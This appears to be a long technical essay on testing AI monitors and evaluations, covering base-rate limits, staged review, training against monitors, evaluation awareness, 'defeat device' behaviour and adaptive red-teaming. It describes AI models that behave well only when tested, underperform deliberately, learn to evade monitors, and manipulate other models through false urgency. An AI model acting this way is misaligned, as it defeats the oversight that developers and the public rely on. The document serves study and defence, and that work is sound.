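If harmful actions are spread evenly across all activity, the share a monitor catches is its coverage times its detection rate. A monitor that reviews 60 per cent of activity and detects 95 per cent of the harmful actions it reviews catches 57 per cent of all harmful actions. Raising its detection rate to 99 per cent would increase this to about 59 per cent, while reviewing all activity at the original detection rate would increase it to 95 per cent.

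Harmful actions may not be spread evenly, though. A new or experimental system could easily be both the last that a company connects to its monitor and the most likely to misbehave. If the unreviewed 40 per cent of activity contained 80 per cent of the harmful actions, the same monitor would catch only 19 per cent of them.

A monitor's records contain only the activity that reached it, so a tester can't measure its coverage from them alone. The tester also needs a separate count of everything the system did, for example from the servers that run the model. Even then, the coverage may be uncertain. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that the METR exercise at OpenAI found that roughly 75 to 94 per cent of one type of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, and 99.2 per cent of another.

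The tester also has to decide whether one case is a single action or a whole episode. If a monitor has an independent 30 per cent chance of flagging each action in a harmful episode of ten actions, it will flag at least one of them 97 per cent of the time. On the same assumption, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per action has an 87 per cent chance of raising at least one alarm during a task of 200 harmless actions. In practice, a monitor that gets one action wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, so it is safer to measure the rates for whole episodes than to calculate them from the rates for single actions.

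The tester should also check when each flag arrives. A flag that arrives after an agent has deleted files can help an investigator, but it comes too late to prevent the deletion. If the monitor is meant to prevent harm, the tester should count only flags that leave someone enough time to act.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor reviews every action, detects 95 per cent of the harmful ones and has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. On an average day it raises

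- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms, and
- 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

About ten thousand alarms therefore arrive for nine or ten real cases, and only one alarm in 1,054 is real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

A monitor that is right about 99 per cent of harmless actions performs much worse than most people expect, because they overlook how rare harmful actions are. This mistake is known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this idea to software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such software. Teaching slides from the University of British Columbia (2012) give figures for a typical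 site: a million records a day, one or two intrusions of about ten records each, and one security officer.

Axelsson's conclusion also holds for the AI example. Perfect detection would catch only one more real case every two days. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000. A tester can't confirm a rate that low with a few thousand harmless examples, because even a monitor with ten times that rate would probably raise no false alarms on them.

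### What the alarms do to reviewers

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm, ten thousand alarms a day take about 333 hours to review, or 42 eight-hour shifts. Acting on every alarm without checking it would interrupt a lot of honest work, and ignoring the alarms would make the monitor useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security and proposes rules for how long to wait before acting on a signal.

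Hiring more reviewers would not entirely solve the problem, because people are bad at watching for rare targets. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre that studies security screening, notes that when targets are rare, performance often declines within the first 30 minutes, and within five to ten minutes if the task is very demanding. One study of airport screeners found a decline after ten minutes when the workload was high. People are also more likely to miss a target simply because it is rare.

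These findings come mostly from visual tasks, and reading an agent's logs may be different. But a reviewer who has correctly dismissed a thousand alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 30 per cent of the real alarms, the combined detection rate of the monitor and reviewers drops from 95 to 66.5 per cent, even though the monitor's performance hasn't changed.

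### Reviewing in stages

A second automated check can screen the alarms before people see them. Suppose it passes on 90 per cent of the real alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Share that are harmful | Time for people to review them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activity | 10 | 999,990 | 1 in 100,000 | 33,333 hours |
| After the first stage | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,054 | 334 hours |
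| After the second stage | 8.6 | 100 | 1 in 13 | 3.6 hours |

One person can now handle the alarms in half a day. However, the two stages together miss about 1.4 harmful actions a day, compared with 0.5 for the first stage alone. It is acceptable for the second stage to be slow and expensive, because it reviews only 1 per cent of the activity.

The second stage's false-alarm rate is the weak point in these sums. The harmless actions that reach it are those the first stage wrongly flagged, so they are harder to judge than ordinary ones. If the second stage passes on 20 per cent of these false alarms instead of 1 per cent, about 2,000 remain and people need 67 hours a day to review them. The tester should therefore measure each stage on the cases that reach it.

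OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers in the company's internal monitoring system. Layer 0 is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. Layer 1 is a model that reviews activity, layer 2 is an agent that investigates, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. People respond at the end. The order suggests that checks needing little compute cover most of the activity and those needing more handle what is left.

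A harmful action gets through a chain like this if any one stage wrongly clears it. If each of five stages, including human review, caught 95 per cent of harmful actions, the whole chain would catch only 77 per cent. A developer can compensate by setting the early stages to flag more, since later stages will remove most of the extra false alarms.

### Fictitious threats in airport luggage

Airports have long measured how well screeners detect rare threats during real work. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the software added the item. If it did, the item disappears and the screener has to examine the bag again in case it contains a real threat.

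Airports typically insert images of fictitious threats into the scans of between 1 and 4 per cent of bags. A screener's hit rate is the share of these threats they spot, and the European Union requires extra training for anyone whose rate falls below a threshold. The inserted images should also keep screeners alert, because screeners see threats more often.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined four years of records from one European airport, covering 1.2 million inserted images and 728 screeners. It compared screeners' hit rates on those images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 per cent of the real items. A screener whose hit rate on inserted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding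 the item in a covert test, equivalent to a detection rate of roughly 85 per cent instead of 79 per cent.

The inserted images help to tell good screeners from bad ones, but they overstate how much screeners would catch. Screeners had higher hit rates on the inserted images than in the covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who scores 90 per cent will detect 90 per cent of real threats. One likely reason is that some images are too easy. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some look artificial, and in an earlier survey screeners thought that about a third of the images at one airport did.

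The measurement also became less reliable over time. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. In the last half-year it took 189, because the average hit rate had risen so far that most screeners scored near the top. They may have become better at the job or more familiar with the images, and the data could not separate the two. A reliability of at least 0.8 is usually recommended for decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that in the last half-year would have taken 324 images per screener, and 82 per cent of the screeners had seen fewer.

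In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger recommended pooling data and using a large library of representative images. Buser and colleagues add that airports should replace the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent.

The airport records could not provide a false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many ordinary bags for good reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid, and the system didn't record those rejections separately. Inserted images also test only how well screeners read X-rays, whereas a covert test can include searches of bags and people.

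An AI developer can do much the same by inserting records of known harmful actions into its reviewers' queue. The records need a hidden label so that nobody launches a real investigation into a fictitious incident. The hit rate, meaning the share of inserted records that reviewers catch, is mainly useful for comparing reviewers and tracking changes over time. The inserted records probably keep reviewers more alert, so the rate may no longer apply if the developer stops inserting them.

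### Where test cases come from

**Recorded incidents** are the most realistic cases because the harm happened in the developer's own systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model it had trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI says it paused access and used those failures to build new evaluations.

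Recorded incidents are of limited use for testing a monitor because there are few of them and somebody had to notice each one. If the monitor itself found most of them, its detection rate on them will be close to 100 per cent, however many other incidents it misses. The best incidents for a test come from another source, such as a complaint or a security alert. AISI partly followed this approach with a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations of AI models. It tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed, and still treats the monitor's counts as minimums.

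Incidents also go out of date as models change. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

**Constructed cases** can cover harms that have not happened yet, and the tester knows the right answer for each. The tester can also make enough of them to measure the detection rate for each type of harm, which recorded incidents rarely allow. However, constructed cases give misleading results if they don't resemble real ones. Harmless cases that look suspicious are just as useful. For instance, an administrator's agent may have good reason to delete thousands of files, and if the monitor flags this every time, reviewers will soon ignore that kind of alarm.

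Only **audits of live traffic** can measure the false-alarm rate in normal use, because the other sources lack the real mixture of work. Audits can also find failures that nobody thought to construct. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to look for these failures by examining how users respond.

Random audits are a poor way to measure detection when harm is rare. If ten actions in a million are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one. The auditor would need to sample about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Oversampling unflagged actions that the monitor scored as slightly suspicious, then weighting the results to correct for this, is more efficient. This finds harmful actions that the monitor almost flagged, but those it scored as entirely innocent will still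 turn up only in the random part of the sample.

OpenAI uses all of these sources. It tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system.

### Keeping some monitors out of training

Developers can also use a monitor in training, by lowering a model's reward whenever the monitor flags it. This may well make the model safer, but it makes the flags much harder to interpret.

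Suppose a model takes 100 harmful actions a week and the monitor flags 90 of them. The developer penalises flagged actions in training, and afterwards the monitor flags only nine a week. The model may now take ten harmful actions a week, with the monitor still detecting 90 per cent of them, or it may still take 100, with the monitor detecting only 9 per cent. Training rewards both outcomes equally because the reward depends on flags, not harm. The second outcome can occur without the model intending to hide anything, because training selects for behaviour that the monitor misses. Similar selection occurred in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training runs, where a weak judge wrongly credited more and more criteria.

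Training changed the kind of harmful action the model takes but did not change the monitor. The monitor may therefore detect its old test cases as well as ever, so retesting it on them won't show whether it catches the new kind of action. To find out, the developer needs either a fresh audit of live traffic or a second monitor that had no part in the training.

Developers keep some monitors out of training. Flags from these monitors should not affect the reward or the choice of training examples. Ideally, developers should not use the flags to decide which version of a model to keep, because choosing the least-flagged of 20 versions also selects for avoiding flags, though far more weakly than training does. A held-out monitor should also work differently from the one used in training. If both look for the same signs, a model that has learned to avoid those signs will get past both.

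When a held-out monitor detects bad behaviour, the developer can often remove the cause instead of training the model against the monitor. For example, if the monitor shows that a model cheats on certain tasks, the developer can repair the grader that rewarded the cheating. The monitor still influences training, but the model isn't rewarded for avoiding flags. This addresses the objection that it seems irresponsible to detect bad behaviour and not train the model out of it. If such repairs aren't enough, the developer may reasonably decide to train against the monitor, but should then stop citing its low flag count as evidence that the model is safe.

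OpenAI has a particular reason to test its monitors carefully, because it uses monitoring to measure whether its models behave as intended. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways to measure this, alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial audits. The company's October description of its monitoring system also has a section on how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to evade the monitor.

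## Checking whether good behaviour is confined to the test

A system that behaves well only during tests could pass every test described so far. A coding agent might work honestly on a benchmark but take shortcuts for customers, and its benchmark score would look the same as an honest agent's. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly used their full emissions controls only during tests. Engineers have since developed a way to look for such behaviour without reading the software, and much of that method also applies to AI.

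### Changing one condition at a time

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which commissioned the road tests that exposed Volkswagen, has a seven-step procedure for finding defeat devices. Bernard, German and colleagues (2019), in *Catching Defeat Devices*, set it out:

1. **Choose a car.** Over 2,000 combinations of model, engine and gearbox were on sale in the EU, so the testers start with cars that roadside sensors or earlier tests have shown to be dirty.
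2. **Confirm the gap.** The car should be clean in the official test and dirty on the road. The road drive comes first, in case the laboratory test puts the car into a mode that lasts.
3. **Fit instruments** before and after the exhaust catalyst, to show which control weakened. They should be independent of the car's computer where possible, because the car could detect a connection.
4. **Test on the road**, moving from ordinary driving towards laboratory conditions, or the other way.
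5. **Test in the laboratory**, moving from the official test towards ordinary driving.
6. **Compare the results with how the equipment should behave.** A catalyst, for example, needs to be hot to work well.
7. **Ask the manufacturer to explain.** Only regulators can demand an answer, so ICCT left this step out.

In the fourth and fifth steps, the testers change one condition at a time, if they can, and look for a jump in emissions. The change can be tiny. When the magazine *Der Spiegel* and the inspection company TÜV Nord investigated claims that Audi and Porsche software sensed a car's tilt, they put a piece of wood under the wheels that stand still during the test. Nitrogen oxide emissions rose to 68 per cent above the limit.

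ICCT tried the full procedure on two Mercedes C-Class diesels, a C180 and a C200. The table combines results from the paper and from ICCT's *A Step-by-Step Methodology for Vehicle Testing to Catch Defeat Devices* (2019).

| Test | Car | Nitrogen oxides, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test, cold engine, 23 °C | C200 | 0.85 |
| The same, with the air conditioning on | C200 | 1.5 |
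| The official test, started with a warm engine | C200 | 2.6 |
| The official speed schedule on a track, warm engine, 16 °C | C200 | 3.3 |
| The EU road test, 7 to 15 °C | C200 | 5.3 |
| Ordinary driving, 2 to 7 °C | C180 | 8.3 |
| A more realistic city cycle in the laboratory, warm engine, 23 °C | C180 | 9.9 |
| The same city cycle at 12 °C | C180 | 16 |
| The same city cycle at 0 °C | C180 | 20 |

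The warm-start result is especially suspicious because a warm engine should pollute less, as its catalyst is already hot. American diesels emit on average 15 per cent as much after a warm restart as after a cold start, but the Mercedes emitted three times as much after a warm start as after a cold one. In the last three rows, only the temperature changed, and emissions doubled.

The testers also drove the C200 around the same track 14 times. From the tenth lap it used less of the fluid that breaks down nitrogen oxides, although the driving and the engine's own emissions had hardly changed. This suggested that the change was triggered by a timer or by a running total of the fluid used. ICCT concluded that both cars probably had several defeat devices, triggered by air temperature, engine temperature and something that accumulates during a drive. In 2018 the German regulator identified five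 devices it considered illegal in a Mercedes van with a similar engine. Mercedes denied wrongdoing.

### Why a gap does not prove a defeat device

Cars can pollute more on the road than in the laboratory without cheating. The engine may be working harder, or the catalyst may be too small for the extra exhaust. Some older European truck engines polluted heavily in cities because their catalysts did not work below about 250 °C, which Bernard and colleagues treat as a weakness of the official test and not necessarily as cheating. ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* therefore also requires findings on what the car sensed and how it changed the emission controls in response.

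The way emissions change helps to separate these cases. Emissions that rise gradually with engine load and fall again afterwards may have an ordinary cause. A sudden step at a particular temperature is harder to explain. Bernard and colleagues consider it clear evidence of a defeat device if emissions stay high after the test conditions return and come down only after a reset, such as restarting the engine. A car that also has high emissions in the official test is probably broken.

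Britain, France and Germany all tested cars after the Volkswagen scandal, but their tests could not make these distinctions. They did nearly all their road tests in winter, so a car that weakened its emissions controls in the cold looked the same as one that had detected by other means that it was on the road. The British testers concentrated on finding copies of Volkswagen's device, so they would have missed anything that worked differently.

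### A definition for AI

In June 2026 Ferrara proposed a definition of a defeat device for AI models. It has three parts: a discriminator, meaning something that separates tests from real use, a concealed switch in behaviour, and a gap in the test's favour. Let M be the model, φ its result on the stated criterion, and π a property that an input either has (π = 1) or lacks (π = 0). The model has a defeat device if, for some measurable π,

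- P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π), so the property is more common in tests than in real use, or less common;
- M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0), so the model behaves differently when the property is present, and neither the model nor its operators declare this;
- E_eval[φ] − E_deploy[φ] ≥ Δ > 0, so the model does better on the stated criterion in tests, by at least some margin Δ.

The definition covers a model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A low score counts as a pass on such a test, so the model meets the stated criterion but defeats the purpose of measuring what it can do. The definition does not cover a safety filter that openly refuses suspicious requests, because its change in behaviour is visible and its operators want the same refusals in real use.

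The formal conditions cover more cases than Ferrara intends. Suppose a benchmark is mostly in English, real users write in many languages, and the model happens to be better at English. If nobody has declared this, all three conditions hold, with "the input is in English" as the property. Ferrara wants to exclude ordinary differences between tests and real use because the behaviour doesn't depend on any property of the input, but here it depends on the language. A tester can avoid the problem by giving the model the same task with and without the suspected cue, as ICCT did with its cars.

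Developers can also easily avoid the definition, which covers only undeclared switches, by declaring theirs. American regulators, by contrast, can reject a device even if the carmaker has declared it.

### When the developer makes the switch

Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard and released a different one. Neither version had to recognise a test. Ferrara treats the routing of the leaderboard's queries to the experimental version as the discriminator. This works only if M stands for everything Meta was serving, not for a single model.

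LMArena later published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, so outsiders could at least see what the voters had seen. Testers can guard against this kind of swap without a theory of how models think. They can test the model's files if the developer releases them. If customers reach the model through the developer's servers, testers can send some of their tasks through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results.

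### Does the definition join unlike things?

Ferrara groups thirty published cases under one heading. Some involve contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training and does better on them than on new questions of the same kind. Others involve models that appear to reason about their overseers and hide what they can do. One could fairly object that these cases have little in common beyond a misleading score.

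They also need different fixes. New questions deal with contamination but do nothing about a model that underperforms on purpose, and neither new questions nor a fix for deliberate underperformance would have helped LMArena. Ferrara answers that a shared definition shows what all the cases have in common. He classifies 19 of the 30 cases as having emerged in training and 11 as engineered, and acknowledges that critics dispute some of the evidence for emergence.

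The objection is right once a tester has found the cause, because the cause's own name is more informative than "defeat device". But a tester who sees a suspicious gap usually doesn't know the cause yet, and a broad category helps them decide what to investigate.

### Probing five kinds of cue

Ferrara's proposed method keeps the task fixed and varies five kinds of cue, one kind at a time. The right-hand column gives simple ways to vary each kind.

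| Kind of cue | What might suggest a test | What the tester could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pattern | Multiple-choice format | Ask the same question in free form |
| Metadata | The account or system settings | Send the task through an ordinary account |
| Identity of the user | Someone who seems to be a researcher | Describe the user as a customer |
| Distribution fingerprint | Questions that resemble a known benchmark | Write new questions of equal difficulty |
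| Signs of oversight | A mention of monitoring | Leave the mention out |

The method produces five numbers, each measuring how much the behaviour changed. If four are small and one is large, the large one suggests which cue the model responds to. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

Nobody has validated the method, which Ferrara presents as a research proposal. It can't find a cue outside the five kinds, much as the British tests could have missed a device unlike Volkswagen's. It also needs almost 700 runs with the cue and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 10 per cent rate of misbehaviour from a 15 per cent rate, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With five comparisons at that level, the chance of finding at least one increase in misbehaviour that isn't real is as high as 23 per cent.

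If a model behaves well whenever it sees any one of three cues that it is being tested, removing just one cue won't change its behaviour. Working from both ends, as ICCT does, helps because a tester can also start from a realistic task and add one cue at a time to see whether each has an effect on its own.

*Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an independent draft, comes closest to testing the idea. Across 32,000 runs on six models, whether a prompt looked like a test or like real use predicted changes in refusals, but no single inserted clause had a reliable effect. If that is right, models may respond to a prompt's overall impression, which testing one cue at a time would measure poorly.

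### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025, testing nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They measured it by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They reported up to 0.83, and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

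The newer *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) corrects some weaknesses in that design. It used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each of twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about where they came from, and the researchers chose the questions that worked best for that model. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, so the leading models of late 2026, released after the study, may do better still.

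These figures measure how well models recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The models also often mistook real use for a test. In a separate comparison, six models called real coding sessions tests 41 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on which company's model had done the work. The style of the model in a transcript can therefore distort the measurement, and accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores.

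Open models, whose internal signals anyone can examine, show a similar trend. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), found that internal recognition of tests rose predictably with size across 15 of these models. But this recognition may involve several distinct abilities. Nayan and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), compared 37 open models and found that different measures of evaluation awareness mostly did not rise and fall together. The apparent recognition in the models' answers was largely sensitivity to benchmark format.

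### What models write about being tested

Many models reason in writing before they answer, and sometimes they write that the task looks like a test. How often they do this varies widely. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models had rates below 5 per cent in every condition.

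The choice of judge may explain much of this variation. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had a judge model rate answers from several versions of the open model Olmo 3. When the judge used a scale of 0 to 3 and was told to choose the lower score when in doubt, it found some awareness in 3 to 6 per cent of answers from the fully trained versions. When it used a scale of 0 to 100, it found some in 57 to 67 per cent of the same answers, so a rate of stated awareness is hard to interpret without the judge's instructions.

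A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed. Heidari and colleagues trained a probe on the internal signals of each of six open models. Every probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer, but the probes' scores were almost useless for predicting which answers would mention a test.

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models that researchers had trained to use a certain coding style more often in tests. After they removed every detected mention of a test from the written reasoning, the models still used the style more often in tests, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Filtering out transcripts that mention a test is therefore a weak safeguard.

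### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers can find the internal signal associated with recognising a test and weaken it while the model works, a technique called steering. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that when Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on a later Claude model, in which weakening one such signal led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so the increases probably didn't come from merely disturbing the model.

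Heidari and colleagues cite two studies that found similar evidence in other developers' models. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that the open model Kimi K2.5 refused more often as a result of writing that it was being tested. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about a test reduced covert actions. At least part of the good behaviour in those tests came from knowing about the test.

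Awareness of a test does not always make a model behave more safely. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits. A model that thinks a harmful request is just an exercise may look worse in the test than it would in real use.

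In other tests, models' awareness of being tested made little difference. When the study of 15 models removed the transcripts its judge had flagged for such awareness, its main comparison hardly changed. The effect of recognising a test on behaviour ranges from negligible to large, depending on the model and the test. No general correction would turn a test score into a prediction about real use, so testers have to check each test and model separately.

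### Making tests more like real use

The most direct remedy is to make the test more realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that the plausibility of the task matters more than the realism of the surrounding scenario, so a detailed imaginary company won't help much if the agent's assignment makes no sense. Ferrara suggests varying the account, the system settings and the apparent user between runs, so that none of them becomes a reliable sign of a test.

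Tests can only be so realistic, because the tester needs to know the right answer and contain any harm, and both requirements can make a task look artificial. AISI found no unprompted sabotage of research in the recent models it tested, but still listed growing evaluation awareness as a limitation of its methods. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each benchmark's results with a measure of how recognisable the benchmark is.

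Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI for replaying real tasks. The tester takes a real conversation, removes the assistant's last reply and has the new model write its own. The request is natural because a real user wrote it, but the earlier replies come from another model. When Li and colleagues removed and rewrote up to nine of the last messages, the original model's style still affected whether the conversation looked like a test.

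Replay works less well for agents than for conversations, which are only text. An agent's task involves files, websites and other people's responses, and the tester has to simulate these once the new agent does something the old one didn't. Real conversations also contain private information, and they only show what people asked of earlier models. People may ask different things of a more capable one.

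After release, developers can compare test results with data from monitoring live traffic, but they have to match the tasks first. Suppose an agent takes shortcuts in 1 per cent of easy tasks and 9 per cent of hard ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 5 per cent. If 80 per cent of customers' tasks are hard, the rate in real use is 7.4 per cent, even though the agent behaves the same way on each kind of task. Comparing easy tasks with easy ones and hard tasks with hard ones removes this false gap. Any gap that remains needs the same follow-up as a gap in a car's results. But most of this data arrives only once people are relying on the model. Limited internal use can provide some of it earlier.

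Internal measurements can show that a model recognises a test even when it never says so. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that probes on Llama-3.3-70B correctly classified current safety tests as tests. With steering, a tester can also weaken the model's internal signal that it is being tested, run the same task and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

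However, a probe may respond to the format of benchmarks rather than to testing itself. Strong steering can also damage a model. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty answers. Researchers therefore need to compare steering with random changes of equal strength, as Anthropic did. Even if steering doesn't change the behaviour, the model may still recognise tests through a signal the researchers didn't find.

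These measurements also need access to the model's internals, which developers of commercial models rarely give to outsiders. An evaluator without that access may have no good way to interpret a clean result. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

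## Judging the result and deciding when to test again

If every attack in a test fails, the control may be strong, but the testers may also have been unskilled or the test too short.

### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to defeat a control, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent and lower when p is higher. Statisticians therefore call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate.

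This bound is about 3/n after n attempts without a success, a shortcut called the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A single success in 300 attempts would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

A control that can be defeated in 1 per cent of attempts gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. The true rate may be far below 1 per cent, but 300 attempts are too few to show that. To show with the same confidence that 200 attempts have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing a success, testers would need about 11,700 attempts with no successes. Making that many attempts usually requires an automated attacker rather than a team of people.

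The attempts also have to be independent. Ten attempts on each of 30 tasks make 300, but if attempts on the same task nearly always end the same way, the 300 provide little more evidence than 30 independent attempts would, and the bound is close to 10 per cent. If someone repairs the control partway through, the count starts again, because the earlier attempts failed against a different control.

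### Attackers who don't use the testers' list

Even a correct bound covers only attempts like those the testers made. If they worked through a list of known attacks, they have estimated how often attacks of that kind succeed, but a real attacker can try something else.

Research on image classifiers, which attackers fool by altering pictures slightly, shows how quickly a list of attacks goes out of date. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts how Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard suite in 2020 and retested more than 50 classifiers with published defences. All but one proved weaker than reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. The suite became the basis of a public leaderboard, but a later attack outperformed it against 16 of 20 defences.

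Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, used no lists. They had one language model, the attacker, play simple economic games against another, the target, and gave the attacker no feedback except its profit. The attacker began with plain instructions to maximise its own payoff. A search program wrote three variations of each set of instructions, tried them against the target, kept the four most profitable sets, and repeated this for five rounds, which produced only a few dozen sets in total. The target stayed the same throughout.

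The attacker was always GPT-5.2, and the targets were six models, including GPT-5.2. For each combination of game and target, the researchers then ran 20 games with the original attacker and 20 with the optimised one. The table gives the range of the attacker's average profit across the six targets.

| Game | Original attacker | Optimised attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a fixed sum | 20.3 to 22.0 | 39.1 to 65.0 |
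| Sealed-bid auction | 4.5 to 14.5 | 16.8 to 29.2 |
| Buying a service | 17.9 to 29.1 | 36.8 to 60.3 |
| Funding a shared project | 14.5 to 21.0 | 30.0 to 70.0 |

The attacker's profit rose in all 24 combinations. In the first game, the players split 100 units and each has costs of 30, so a deal leaves 40 units of profit to share. If the attacker makes more than 40, the target has accepted a loss when it could have refused the deal and broken even. The optimised attacker averaged more than 40 against five of the six targets.

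Ranking the targets in this game by the attacker's profit puts GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2 in the wrong order for anyone who cares about the target's losses. The attacker averaged only 39.1 against GPT-5.2, which made it look like the strongest target, but GPT-5.2 itself lost 13.1 on average. Both figures can be right only if about 7 of the 20 games ended without a deal and GPT-5.2 lost about 20 units on average in the others. The attacker made more against Kimi-K2, 42.4, but Kimi-K2 lost only 2.4.

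The optimised attacker relied mostly on hard bargaining, such as false urgency and invented constraints, though it sometimes posed as an official. A filter built from known attack phrases could easily have let many of these messages through as ordinary negotiation.

The study compared the optimised attacker with the same attacker before the search, not with a fixed attack list. The results therefore show how much a little adaptation adds, and only indirectly how much a fixed list would miss. The paper presents its confidence intervals as being for the gains, but they fit the final averages. This hardly matters because the gains are large and consistent.

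The researchers also had each target write itself a short list of rules based on its worst games. With these rules, every target made an average profit in the first game, ranging from 1.6 to 9.3 units. That is still well below the 20 units of an even split, and the attacker in this retest had no chance to adapt to the new rules. In preliminary tests with a newly optimised attacker, most targets resisted it, but a minority needed further rounds of training.

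A monitor's miss rate also depends on the choice of attack. In a UK AI Security Institute study, one monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of harmful cases, depending on how the testers generated them (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*; Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*).

### What a test report must state

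Readers can't tell which attacks a clean result covers unless the report describes the test in some detail. It should state:

- **Skill and access.** Who the testers were, what comparable controls they had defeated before, and whether they could read the source code. Practice exercises are a poor guide to skill. Talluri cites an experiment in which AI agents defeated 75 per cent of the defences in stylised exercises but only 13 per cent of real ones.
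- **Effort.** The number of attempts, distinct approaches and hours, and whether the testers could learn from each failure.
- **How the testers judged success.** The exact rule, who or what applied it, and the result with a second judge, because a change of judge alone can more than double the measured rate.
- **The legitimate pass rate**, with the number of honest attempts behind it. If 30 honest submissions all pass, the rule of three still allows a wrongful rejection rate of up to about 10 per cent.
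- **Shared failures.** How many attacks got past more than one layer of control.

The report should also give the success rate of the best single attack. In Talluri's tests of image classifiers, robustness to the worst kind of attack was 23.5 percentage points below the average.

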